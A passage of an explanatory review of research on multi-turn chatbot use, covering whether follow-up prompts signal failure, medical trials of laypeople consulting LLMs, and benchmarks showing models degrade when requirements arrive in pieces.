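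The researchers conclude that extended interaction signals difficulty rather than productive use, though it is a fairly weak warning sign. A developer who flagged every conversation with a follow-up would catch 36 of the 45 failures, but 70% of the flags would be wrong.

One student sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The student described the answers as "helpful" but said the chatbot "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time," mentioning wrong citations and facts. According to the researchers, nothing in the transcript revealed a failure, as with the failures that users left unmentioned in other logs. Counting turns would not have shown whether the extra prompts signaled trouble or progress either, since the student found the conversation both useful and unreliable.

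### Why failed conversations run longer

People usually stop when they have what they want, so easy successes are usually single-prompt conversations. Suppose 100 people each send a prompt, and 70 get a good answer and stop. Of the other 30, 10 give up and 20 try again, half of them successfully. Then 70 of the 80 single-prompt conversations succeed, compared with 10 of the 20 longer ones.

| | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
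|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Two prompts | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The two-prompt conversations fail four times as often, but trying again reduced total failures from 30 to 20. A similar process could explain the MonitrLLM figures.

Task difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the number of prompts and the outcome. A hard task is more likely to need several prompts and more likely to fail however many the user sends. One student in the study wrote that ChatGPT had fixed a small syntax error. Another spent a long session on a coding problem, never solved it and switched to a different programming language.

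Sorting conversations by broad task type does not remove this problem. Coding had the highest follow-up rate (80.0%) and a high failure rate (32.0%), which fits the idea that difficulty drives both. But writing and planning had the same follow-up rate, 69.2%, and very different failure rates, 26.9% and 11.5%. If each conversation had failed at the average rate for its type, roughly 24% of those with follow-ups and 22% of the rest would have failed. (This assumes that the types whose follow-up rates the paper does not give all share one rate.) Most of the actual gap must therefore come from differences between tasks of the same type, such as fixing a syntax error and fixing an obscure bug, or from users' tendency to stop after a success.

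To find out whether another prompt helps or harms, researchers would need to control who sends one. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) did this without human users. They gave four models 50 problems in each of three areas (scientific ideas, code and mathematics), then sent 11 scripted requests to improve each answer. Some requests were vague, such as "Improve it", and others were specific, such as asking for more detail on each step.

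The effect of extra prompts depended on the task and the request. In coding, the stronger models did best on their first answer, with Claude Sonnet 4 passing the tests on as many as 90% of problems. Their pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. In mathematics, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached about 82% accuracy by the twelfth turn when a script kept asking it to elaborate. It finished at about 34% when the prompt was "Improve it" and about 44% when it was "Make it better".

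Those coding results probably exaggerate the danger for real users. The script kept prompting for improvements even when the code already worked, and each prompt included only the model's previous answer, not the original task. A person with working code would usually stop, and an ordinary chatbot would still have the first request in its context.

### Adjusting a design in Adobe Express

Some follow-ups come from users who could not have stated their preference until they saw a result. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2027) examined this in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, a paper released in October 2026 ahead of a conference. They used August 2026 data from Adobe Express, a design tool where people can search a gallery of templates themselves or ask an AI assistant, either in a chat or inside the editor.

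| | Gallery search | Assistant: chat | Assistant: editor | Assistant: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformulation rate | 33.1% | 44.4% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| Abandonment rate | 53.3% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

Chat users reformulated more than gallery searchers did. Liang and colleagues thought a naive reading would predict the opposite, since chat users do not have to inspect a list of search results. They argue that the two rates measure different behaviour. Gallery searchers usually reformulate to find better results, while chat users mostly do so to adjust a design they have already seen, with requests such as "make it bluer".

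The higher rate applies only to the chat. Across the whole assistant, people reformulated slightly less than they did in the gallery. If Adobe calculated the overall rate as a simple weighted average, chat accounts for only about 4% of the assistant's activity, because the overall rate is so close to the editor's.

The word "mostly" is also an inference. Liang and colleagues point out that most chat prompts never triggered a search, so those users could not have been reacting to search results, but they do not report reading and classifying the follow-ups. A follow-up such as "make it bluer" or "make it shorter" could be a complaint or an ordinary next step.

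Liang and colleagues propose splitting the measure in two:

- **Search reformulation** means that the user tries again to find something because the need is still unresolved. Adobe would count this only on turns where the assistant had run a search.
- **Downstream correction** means that the user changes an answer, edit or generated design but keeps any template or image that the search supplied.

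This would stop a request for a different font from counting against the search engine. It would not separate disappointed users from satisfied ones, because a downstream correction could come from either. Adobe has not yet measured the two kinds separately because its logs lack identifiers that link each search to what the user did next.

The abandonment figures from such logs can easily mislead. When a chat user leaves the chat to export a finished design, Adobe's system records the export in another session, so the chat looks abandoned. The measured share of chat users who took a meaningful action ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions the team counted.

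### Iteration as a sign of skill

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 substantive conversations, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026 on its chat website, Claude.ai. Claude Sonnet 4 checked each one for 11 behaviours that the company associates with using AI well.

Iteration and refinement was the most common behaviour, appearing in 85.7% of conversations. Anthropic defines this as building on earlier exchanges to refine the work, rather than accepting the first answer and moving on to a new task. The definition covers both revisions and extensions. The rate cannot be compared with MonitrLLM's 61.5%, because Anthropic had removed conversations that ended after one prompt.

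Conversations with iteration contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in those without. The table gives some of the rates Anthropic reported. "Artifacts" are outputs such as documents, code and apps.

| Behaviour | With iteration | Without iteration | With artifacts | Without artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | | | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarifies the goal | 54.5% | 30.9% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
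| Specifies a format | 32.4% | 16.1% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Points out missing context | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions the reasoning | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |

In the study, people who refined their work in conversations with several exchanges also tended to do other things that Anthropic considers skilled. This does not show that refining made the work better, because Anthropic did not measure how the conversations turned out. The company describes its findings as correlational and suggests that a common factor, such as task complexity, may explain them.

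Part of the association may be automatic, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to show each behaviour, and a user can question Claude's reasoning only after seeing some of it. The same message can also show both skill and trouble. The chemical engineering student's correction about density showed expertise but was needed only because ChatGPT had made a mistake.

The artifact figures are evidence against treating iteration as a general measure of skill. People producing artifacts refined their work more often but questioned the reasoning and pointed out missing context less often. Anthropic suggests that users may think polished work is finished, or may test it outside the chat, for instance by running the code.

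Two other reports come closer to linking iteration with results. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users iterated more, and Claude judged their conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 points more often within the same narrowly defined tasks. They may have learned to correct Claude more effectively. But people who had little success with Claude may have left before reaching six months, and the early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

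*New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, January 2026) estimated how long a task could be, measured by the time a person would need, before Claude's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was about 19 hours for tasks in chats, compared with about two hours when the testing organisation METR tested the same model on a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic thinks chat users may have done better partly because they could break a task into steps and let Claude correct course. It also acknowledges that users bring tasks they expect to work, so the difference does not measure how much their follow-ups helped.

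### Counting turns in older systems

Developers disagreed about what turn counts meant before ChatGPT. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) proposes the average number of turns per session as a measure of success, on the grounds that people talk longer to a companion they like. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) says that a search engine should answer at once, customer service may need several turns, and a social chatbot should sustain ten or more. A general-purpose chatbot does all three jobs, so no single target for the number of turns suits it. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, still uses the number of words a user types as a proxy for engagement.

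Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, describe how they came to distrust such counts. They had placed voice assistants in the homes of older adults with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners, and at first treated frequent use as a sign of success. But some of the heaviest users were unhappy, and their totals included repeated failed attempts. In a smaller study of medication reminders with seven pairs, about 38% of user interactions arose from misunderstandings. These assistants predated large language models and understood only a limited set of commands, so the percentage is weak evidence about current chatbots.

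In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, estimated satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users turned to correcting errors. By contrast, Liu, Karimnazarov and White found no link between satisfaction and the number of prompts, though they required participants to send at least four.

Research on web search suggests that what people type, as well as how often, can help show whether they are struggling. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, had people label 3,000 search sessions, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 queries and struggling sessions averaged 4.36, a difference that was not significant. But struggling searchers' later queries were more similar to their first one. The people labeling the sessions could see the queries, so they may have used that similarity to decide who was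 struggling.

Struggling searchers often succeed eventually. In *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) analysed nearly 7.5 million search tasks in which the first two queries had led to no clicks or only very brief visits. About 40% ended in apparent success, meaning that the searcher clicked a result and then did nothing on the search engine for at least 30 seconds. One person looking for a golf tournament typed "us open", then "us open golf", then a query with the wrong year. The fourth query, "watch us open live streaming", led to a page offering the broadcast.

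## Medical questions asked by members of the public

Logs show what people typed, but not how well the same model would have done with a complete request. In the randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), three language models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases when given a written description of the patient. Members of the public who read the same descriptions and asked the same models for help named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although they could send as many prompts as they liked. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

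### Ten invented patients

Three doctors developed ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a cold. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. Bean and colleagues accepted a condition as relevant if any of the four had listed it for that patient.

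The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot. One describes a 20-year-old engineering student's sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, as well as his daily life and medical history.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each of them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

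### Where the correct answers got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

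People with a chatbot were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group without one, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. This implies that at most about 48% of the control group's answers named a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all four groups, about 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

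The second row of the table shows that the loss occurred in two stages. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less than when they worked alone. In at least 34% of all conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's final answer did not include one. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, this happened in about half of the conversations in which it mentioned a relevant condition.

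Participants also had to pick out the relevant conditions from those the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably overstates how much worse people did. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so a model that listed several had more chances to match the doctors than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. Participants who had already decided to go to hospital may also have seen little reason to name a second condition. The control group answered the same question, so this doesn't explain why people with chatbots did worse than people without them. For the level of care,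 which allowed only one choice, the average gap between models alone and models with users was at least 12 points, though it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the text of the scenarios, including the irrelevant details. Doctors had written that text, and few patients could describe their own symptoms so thoroughly. An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* was therefore partly right to call the comparison somewhat misleading, though the expert thought that people with relevant expertise had probably written separate queries for the models. The 94.9% shows what a model can do with a complete account, which is also what a single-prompt benchmark measures.

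If people leave important symptoms out of their first prompts, the chance that the first answer succeeds (s in the formula for success after one retry) is lower than a benchmark suggests. Their overall success rate then exceeds the benchmark's only if retries more than make up the difference.

Models that did better when tested without users also did not reliably do better with them. When tested alone, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 at identifying the right level of care, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions when tested alone, yet it mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversations with users. This reversal could be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap.

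### What people left out and what the models misread

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own initiative, while the other nine did not. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

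One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Any of these details might have pointed to gallstones. The participant may not have known that they mattered, and a plausible but wrong answer would not have shown that they were missing.

Two people given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a type of stroke. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that doctors learn which questions to ask when a patient leaves out such a detail. It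 also describes the stiff neck as a sign of a very serious problem, so the first person's message was already a reason for a follow-up question about the onset.

One participant deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the conditions the model had suggested. Several participants mainly asked yes-or-no questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say.

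Adding information did not always help. In two of the 30 conversations, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One conversation included part of a US phone number and advice to call "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

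Some participants corrected the model. In a scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it to a correct conclusion. Bean and colleagues give this as an example and do not count such cases, so the trial provides no estimate of how often a retry works.

It is less clear from the transcripts why people passed over correct suggestions. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seemed to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide when about two-thirds of the suggested conditions are wrong. The choice might have been easier if the chatbot had said which possibility was most urgent and which symptom would distinguish it from the others, but the trial did not test this.

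### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model.

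The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in 56 of 60 comparisons, which covered three models, ten scenarios and two outcomes (conditions and level of care). In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they could not be used to predict which scenarios people would find hard.

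Part of that missing correlation may be due to the small number of questions. Only six concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, and one lucky answer out of six raises a score by 17 percentage points. A question also only had to mention a relevant condition, so it could test something other than recognising that condition. Neither problem explains why the scores were so much higher than the users' results.

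For the second test, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and asked it to use plain language. In each conversation, GPT-4o consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

| | Model alone | Simulated patients | Human participants with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
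| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | below 44.2% |

The simulated patients lost more than half as many points as the human participants when naming conditions, but none when choosing the level of care. Their choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

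The simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios were difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are rough because each rests on ten scenarios. Other ways of simulating users may predict difficulty better.

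### Fifteen people thinking aloud

Another study gives some idea of why people's first messages were incomplete. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud while looking for health information with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Participants were aged 21 to 78, and four had never used such a chatbot. Each received two invented scenarios on subjects such as migraines, insomnia or high blood pressure.

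Nine of the 15 participants had trouble working out how to begin or what to include. One asked, "should I start with some of my symptoms or give my entire medical history?" Five wanted to see whether they could trust the chatbot before telling it anything personal, and some of them opened with trial questions such as "what are migraines?" Four avoided personal details and asked only general questions. Both kinds of prompt would look underspecified in a log, but the participants had left out details on purpose.

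Eleven participants found it hard to put physical sensations into words. If an answer seemed off, they often couldn't tell whether the chatbot had misunderstood them or they had omitted something. Ramesh and colleagues describe several ways in which people then revised their prompts:

- Eight tried different wordings of the same symptom. One clarified that the dizziness was "not spinning, more like faintness", and others went from "heavy head" to "head pressure" to "tight band around my head".
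- Three people new to chatbots asked it to turn their description into medical terms, and then used those terms in later prompts.
- Six handed over the task and told the chatbot to ask them questions. When it replied with an overwhelming list, one of them asked for one question at a time.

Seven participants said they had to guess how to reword their prompts because the chatbot didn't show what it had misunderstood or what was missing. Five, including all four who had never used a chatbot before, said they kept getting similar answers however they reworded the prompt. They didn't know whether to keep making small changes or try something else.

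Six people realised partway through that they had left something out, such as a symptom being worse at night. They added it and asked whether the advice changed. Most found that it rarely did once the chatbot had settled on an explanation, and four started again with the detail included from the beginning. They found restarting tiring but thought it was the only reliable way to stop the omission from affecting later answers. Controlled tests that give models a task in pieces can show whether they were right.

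The participants also described problems reading the answers, which may help explain why people in the trial passed over correct suggestions. Eight were unsure how to interpret long blocks of text that did not indicate which points mattered most. One said she might start with the first cause listed and convince herself it was right. Some coped by reading only the bold headings or the closing summary.

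These counts come from 15 people, so they can't show how common each problem is among chatbot users. The researchers did not check whether the reworded prompts produced medically better answers, or whether answers that felt the same to participants really were the same. Being asked to explain every step may have made participants more hesitant. They were also describing sensations from a written scenario. This could have made the wording harder to find, because some of them may never have felt those sensations, or easier, because the scenario stayed on the screen beside the chat.

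The trial by Bean and colleagues shares this last limitation. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to persist, but they may also be frightened or in pain. Using invented patients avoided putting anyone at risk and let the researchers give everyone the same cases.

### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

Newer models have replaced the three in the trial, but no published study appears to have repeated the full comparison with them. The old models on their own already scored close to 95% at naming conditions, so better medical knowledge alone could hardly raise that score. It might improve the advice on the level of care, which the old models got right only a little over half the time. For naming conditions, most of the possible improvement is in getting the necessary details from users and helping them act on the answer.

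Huazhong University of Science and Technology has finished a trial that could answer the question. It enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a copy of the official registration. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, another listing, describes a comparison of people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors. The trial's results do not appear to have been published, and any DeepSeek model available in mid-2025 is now outdated too.

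Most other recent work tests newer systems without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's health chatbot, given 60 written cases, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) objects that this test forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. It reports tests of five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes the failures to the format. This criticism would apply to many single-prompt tests, but a fairer format still does not show what a worried person would type or do next.

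*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues more broadly that medical benchmarks start with a case someone has already put into usable form, so they skip the stage when a patient's concern is vague, played down or wrongly framed. The paper proposes scoring what a model does at that stage, including whether it asks the key questions first and corrects an unsafe plan.

There is better evidence that asking users questions helps. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, following either a standard medical history or questions the model chose itself.

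About 1,200 participants later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and doctors reviewed 517 of these cases. They counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The two versions based on a standard history were correct in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, but this difference was not significant. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-guided version, by 27.57% on average.

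This suggests that a chatbot can recover much of what people leave out of their first message, without waiting for them to notice the omission and revise. The size of the benefit is less certain, because only about a third of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If the longer interviews drove away impatient users or those with vague symptoms, the people who stayed may have been easier to diagnose.

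The result also concerns only the first of the two losses in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Breda and colleagues attribute the trial's fall in accuracy largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from nonexperts. But more of that fall happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and *SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. The study also did not test the model alone on a complete description, so it cannot show how much of the gap remains.

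People seem willing to answer when a chatbot asks for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one trained to ask for context. Participants rated the second more helpful and more relevant to their situation. Its screen layout was also different, with the best answer so far in a separate column, which may have raised the ratings. The researchers did not measure whether its answers were more accurate or whether people made better decisions after reading them.

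## The same task given at once or in pieces

Four people in the think-aloud study of health questions started a new chat because adding a forgotten symptom rarely changed the advice. Controlled tests suggest that this was reasonable. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks both as one complete prompt and as a series of short messages. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. This is good evidence that models handle scattered requirements badly, but weaker evidence about real conversations, because a language model played the user and hardly ever objected to a bad answer.

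### Splitting a benchmark question

Laban and colleagues call their method sharding. It turns a complete benchmark question into several short messages, or shards, that together contain the same information. One example is a problem from GSM-8K. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The sharded version spreads the problem over five messages:

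1. The user's friend Josh has sold his home, and the user wants to know his profit.
2. He bought it for $80,000.
3. He spent $50,000 on repairs.
4. The value of the house went up by 150%.
5. The user knows nothing more and asks for the profit.

The intended answer is $70,000. A rise of 150% on $80,000 is $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000, and Josh has spent $130,000.

Suppose a model answers after the third message, before the user has mentioned the rise in value. It might assume that the repairs added exactly what they cost, which makes the house worth $130,000 and the profit zero. When the fourth message arrives, the model may apply the 150% increase to that $130,000, giving a house value of $325,000 and a profit of $195,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the user never gave the $130,000 figure.

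That failure is invented, but one of the recorded conversations went wrong in a similar way. The simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries and gave no details. The model made up four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and kept adjusting their calories as the user supplied the real facts. Andrew had baked 200 mini cinnamon rolls at 200 calories each and 300 mini blueberry muffins at 150 each, for a total of 85,000 calories. The model calculated both subtotals, but its last answer was 45,000, which covers only the muffins.

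A language model first split and reworded the questions, and the researchers then reviewed and edited every one. They prepared about 100 questions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software functions ("actions"), solving mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents.

In most of the tests, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole question, chose the piece that best fitted the conversation so far, and revealed at most one piece per message. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming. Other programs checked each reply for an answer and graded any they found. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, and the best answer counted. A model could therefore have five tries at a question split into five pieces, but only one at the complete prompt.

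The full study compares five ways of delivering the same information:

| Name in the paper | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original question in one prompt |
| Concat | All the pieces as a bulleted list in one prompt |
| Sharded | One piece per message |
| Recap | One piece per message, then a final message that restates them all |
| Snowball | One piece per message, with all the earlier pieces repeated each time |

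The bulleted list controls for information that can be lost when a question is reworded. For example, "this increased the value" can become a separate remark that no longer mentions the repairs. If the rewording caused the trouble, models would also do badly with the list.

### Mean score, aptitude and unreliability

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Laban and colleagues ran every question ten times under each of the three main conditions. From the ten scores, each between 0 and 100, they calculated three measures and then averaged them over all the questions:

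- The mean score is the ordinary average.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile, which estimates how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good runs and bad ones.

An example adapted from the paper shows how the same drop in the mean can have different causes. A model attempts ten questions ten times each, and each attempt scores 0 or 100.

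| | Always solved | Solved in 6 or 7 runs out of 10 | Never solved | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts | 9 questions | 0 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Pieces, if aptitude falls | 6 questions | 0 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Pieces, if reliability falls | 0 questions | 9 | 1 | 60 | 90 | 90 |

If aptitude falls, the model can no longer solve three of the nine questions. If reliability falls, it can still solve all of them, but it gets each one wrong three or four times in ten.

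These measures are crude when answers are graded only as pass or fail. Two correct runs out of ten are enough for an aptitude of 100. If a model's success rate dropped from 95% to 50% on every question, the measures would usually show almost no loss of aptitude and a very large rise in unreliability.

### How much the models lost

The main experiment covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table gives the models' average score on each task, recalculated from the paper's results. Two models could not do the summary task because the documents were too long for them.

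| Task | Complete prompt | List in one prompt | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

When the information came in pieces rather than all at once, aptitude fell by about 16%, unreliability rose by 112%, and the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same question averaged about 50 points.

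Laban and colleagues report that giving the list in one prompt kept 95.1% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. This control is not fully independent, because they had discarded any question whose list version scored below 80% of the original in early tests. But that filter could not have produced the large gap in scores between the list and the separate messages.

The paper also describes the result as a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative fall of only 28%. The 39% is an average of the percentage drops for each model and task. It includes captions and summaries, where even complete prompts scored low, so a drop of the same number of points is a larger percentage. The averages in the table are 65.7 for complete prompts and 39.3 for prompts given in pieces, a fall of 26.4 points, or 40%. The 25 points and the 39% therefore fit the same results, but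 the starting level of 90% looks too high for them.

Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores, and so did o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On individual tasks, giving the request in pieces could reverse the models' single-prompt ranking. With complete prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 on the actions task and Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.0. With the same requests in pieces, Gemini scored 36.3 and Llama 71.0.

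In a smaller experiment on more complex questions, splitting a single prompt into two pieces raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 points to 49, and splitting it into eight raised it to 71. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two, which fits GPT-4o-mini's results better than GPT-4o's.

The drop did not appear in a translation task, where each message added two more German sentences. The model could translate the new sentences without changing its earlier translations, but in the house problem, the rise in value changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues expect losses mainly in tasks where the model has to produce something complex and a late detail affects all of it.

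### Four possible causes

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for patterns that accompanied failure and propose four causes:

- Models answer too early. In the code and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.
- Models build on their earlier wrong answers. Their solutions grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete prompt.
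- Models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the eighth version of a summary, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest message, 13% to those from the first, and only 8% to those from the second or third.
- Models write too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with shorter replies scored higher, perhaps because long replies contain more assumptions.

These patterns fit the pastry conversation well, but they are correlations. A model may answer early because a question looks simple, or write at length because it is already confused. Later experiments test cause better by changing the model's behaviour or editing its replies.

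Two simple remedies barely helped. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average by about one point. Minimizing the randomness in its wording made it much more consistent with complete prompts, but its unreliability stayed at about 30 points when the prompt came in pieces. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation.

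### Restating everything or starting again

In the recap condition, a final message after the last piece tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, lists every requirement again and asks for another try, as a frustrated user might. Laban and colleagues tested this and the snowball condition on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Delivery | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 93.0 | 86.8 |
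| List in one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, repeating earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, then a full restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The model then had the same facts as in the single list, so the rest of the loss must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

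These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a retry works (r in the formula for success after one retry). GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the conversations that gave the task in pieces. If the successful conversations stayed successful, the restatement fixed 17.5 of the 40.9 percentage points, so r was about 43%. Given the list in a new chat, GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time. Even if all those failures were on questions it had also failed in pieces, the new chat would have fixed at least 31.8 of the 40.9 points, or 78%. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives about 32% in the old chat and at least 69% in a new one.

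Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation is going badly to start a new one, with all their requirements in a single first prompt. They suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into the new chat. They did not test this with people, and the chatbot's version could carry over its own mistakes. For example, if its summary of the pastry conversation included the chocolate croissant, the second attempt would go wrong too.

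Some evidence supports that worry. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7. When a second model instead rewrote the conversation as one complete request, following rules it had learned from a few failed examples, the average reached 73.9. One rule was to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the AI's. A person who restarts by hand could follow the same rule.

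Starting again also has a cost, as Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, point out. It throws away what the model had understood correctly, and the model may make the same mistake again. Their alternative, Loci, keeps a record of how the assistant interpreted each message. Suppose that someone booking a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." After the user rejects the proposed flight, Loci estimates how likely each remaining flight is to be the one the user wants. The suspicion attached to an interpretation is

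c = Σ b(x)[1 − m(x)]

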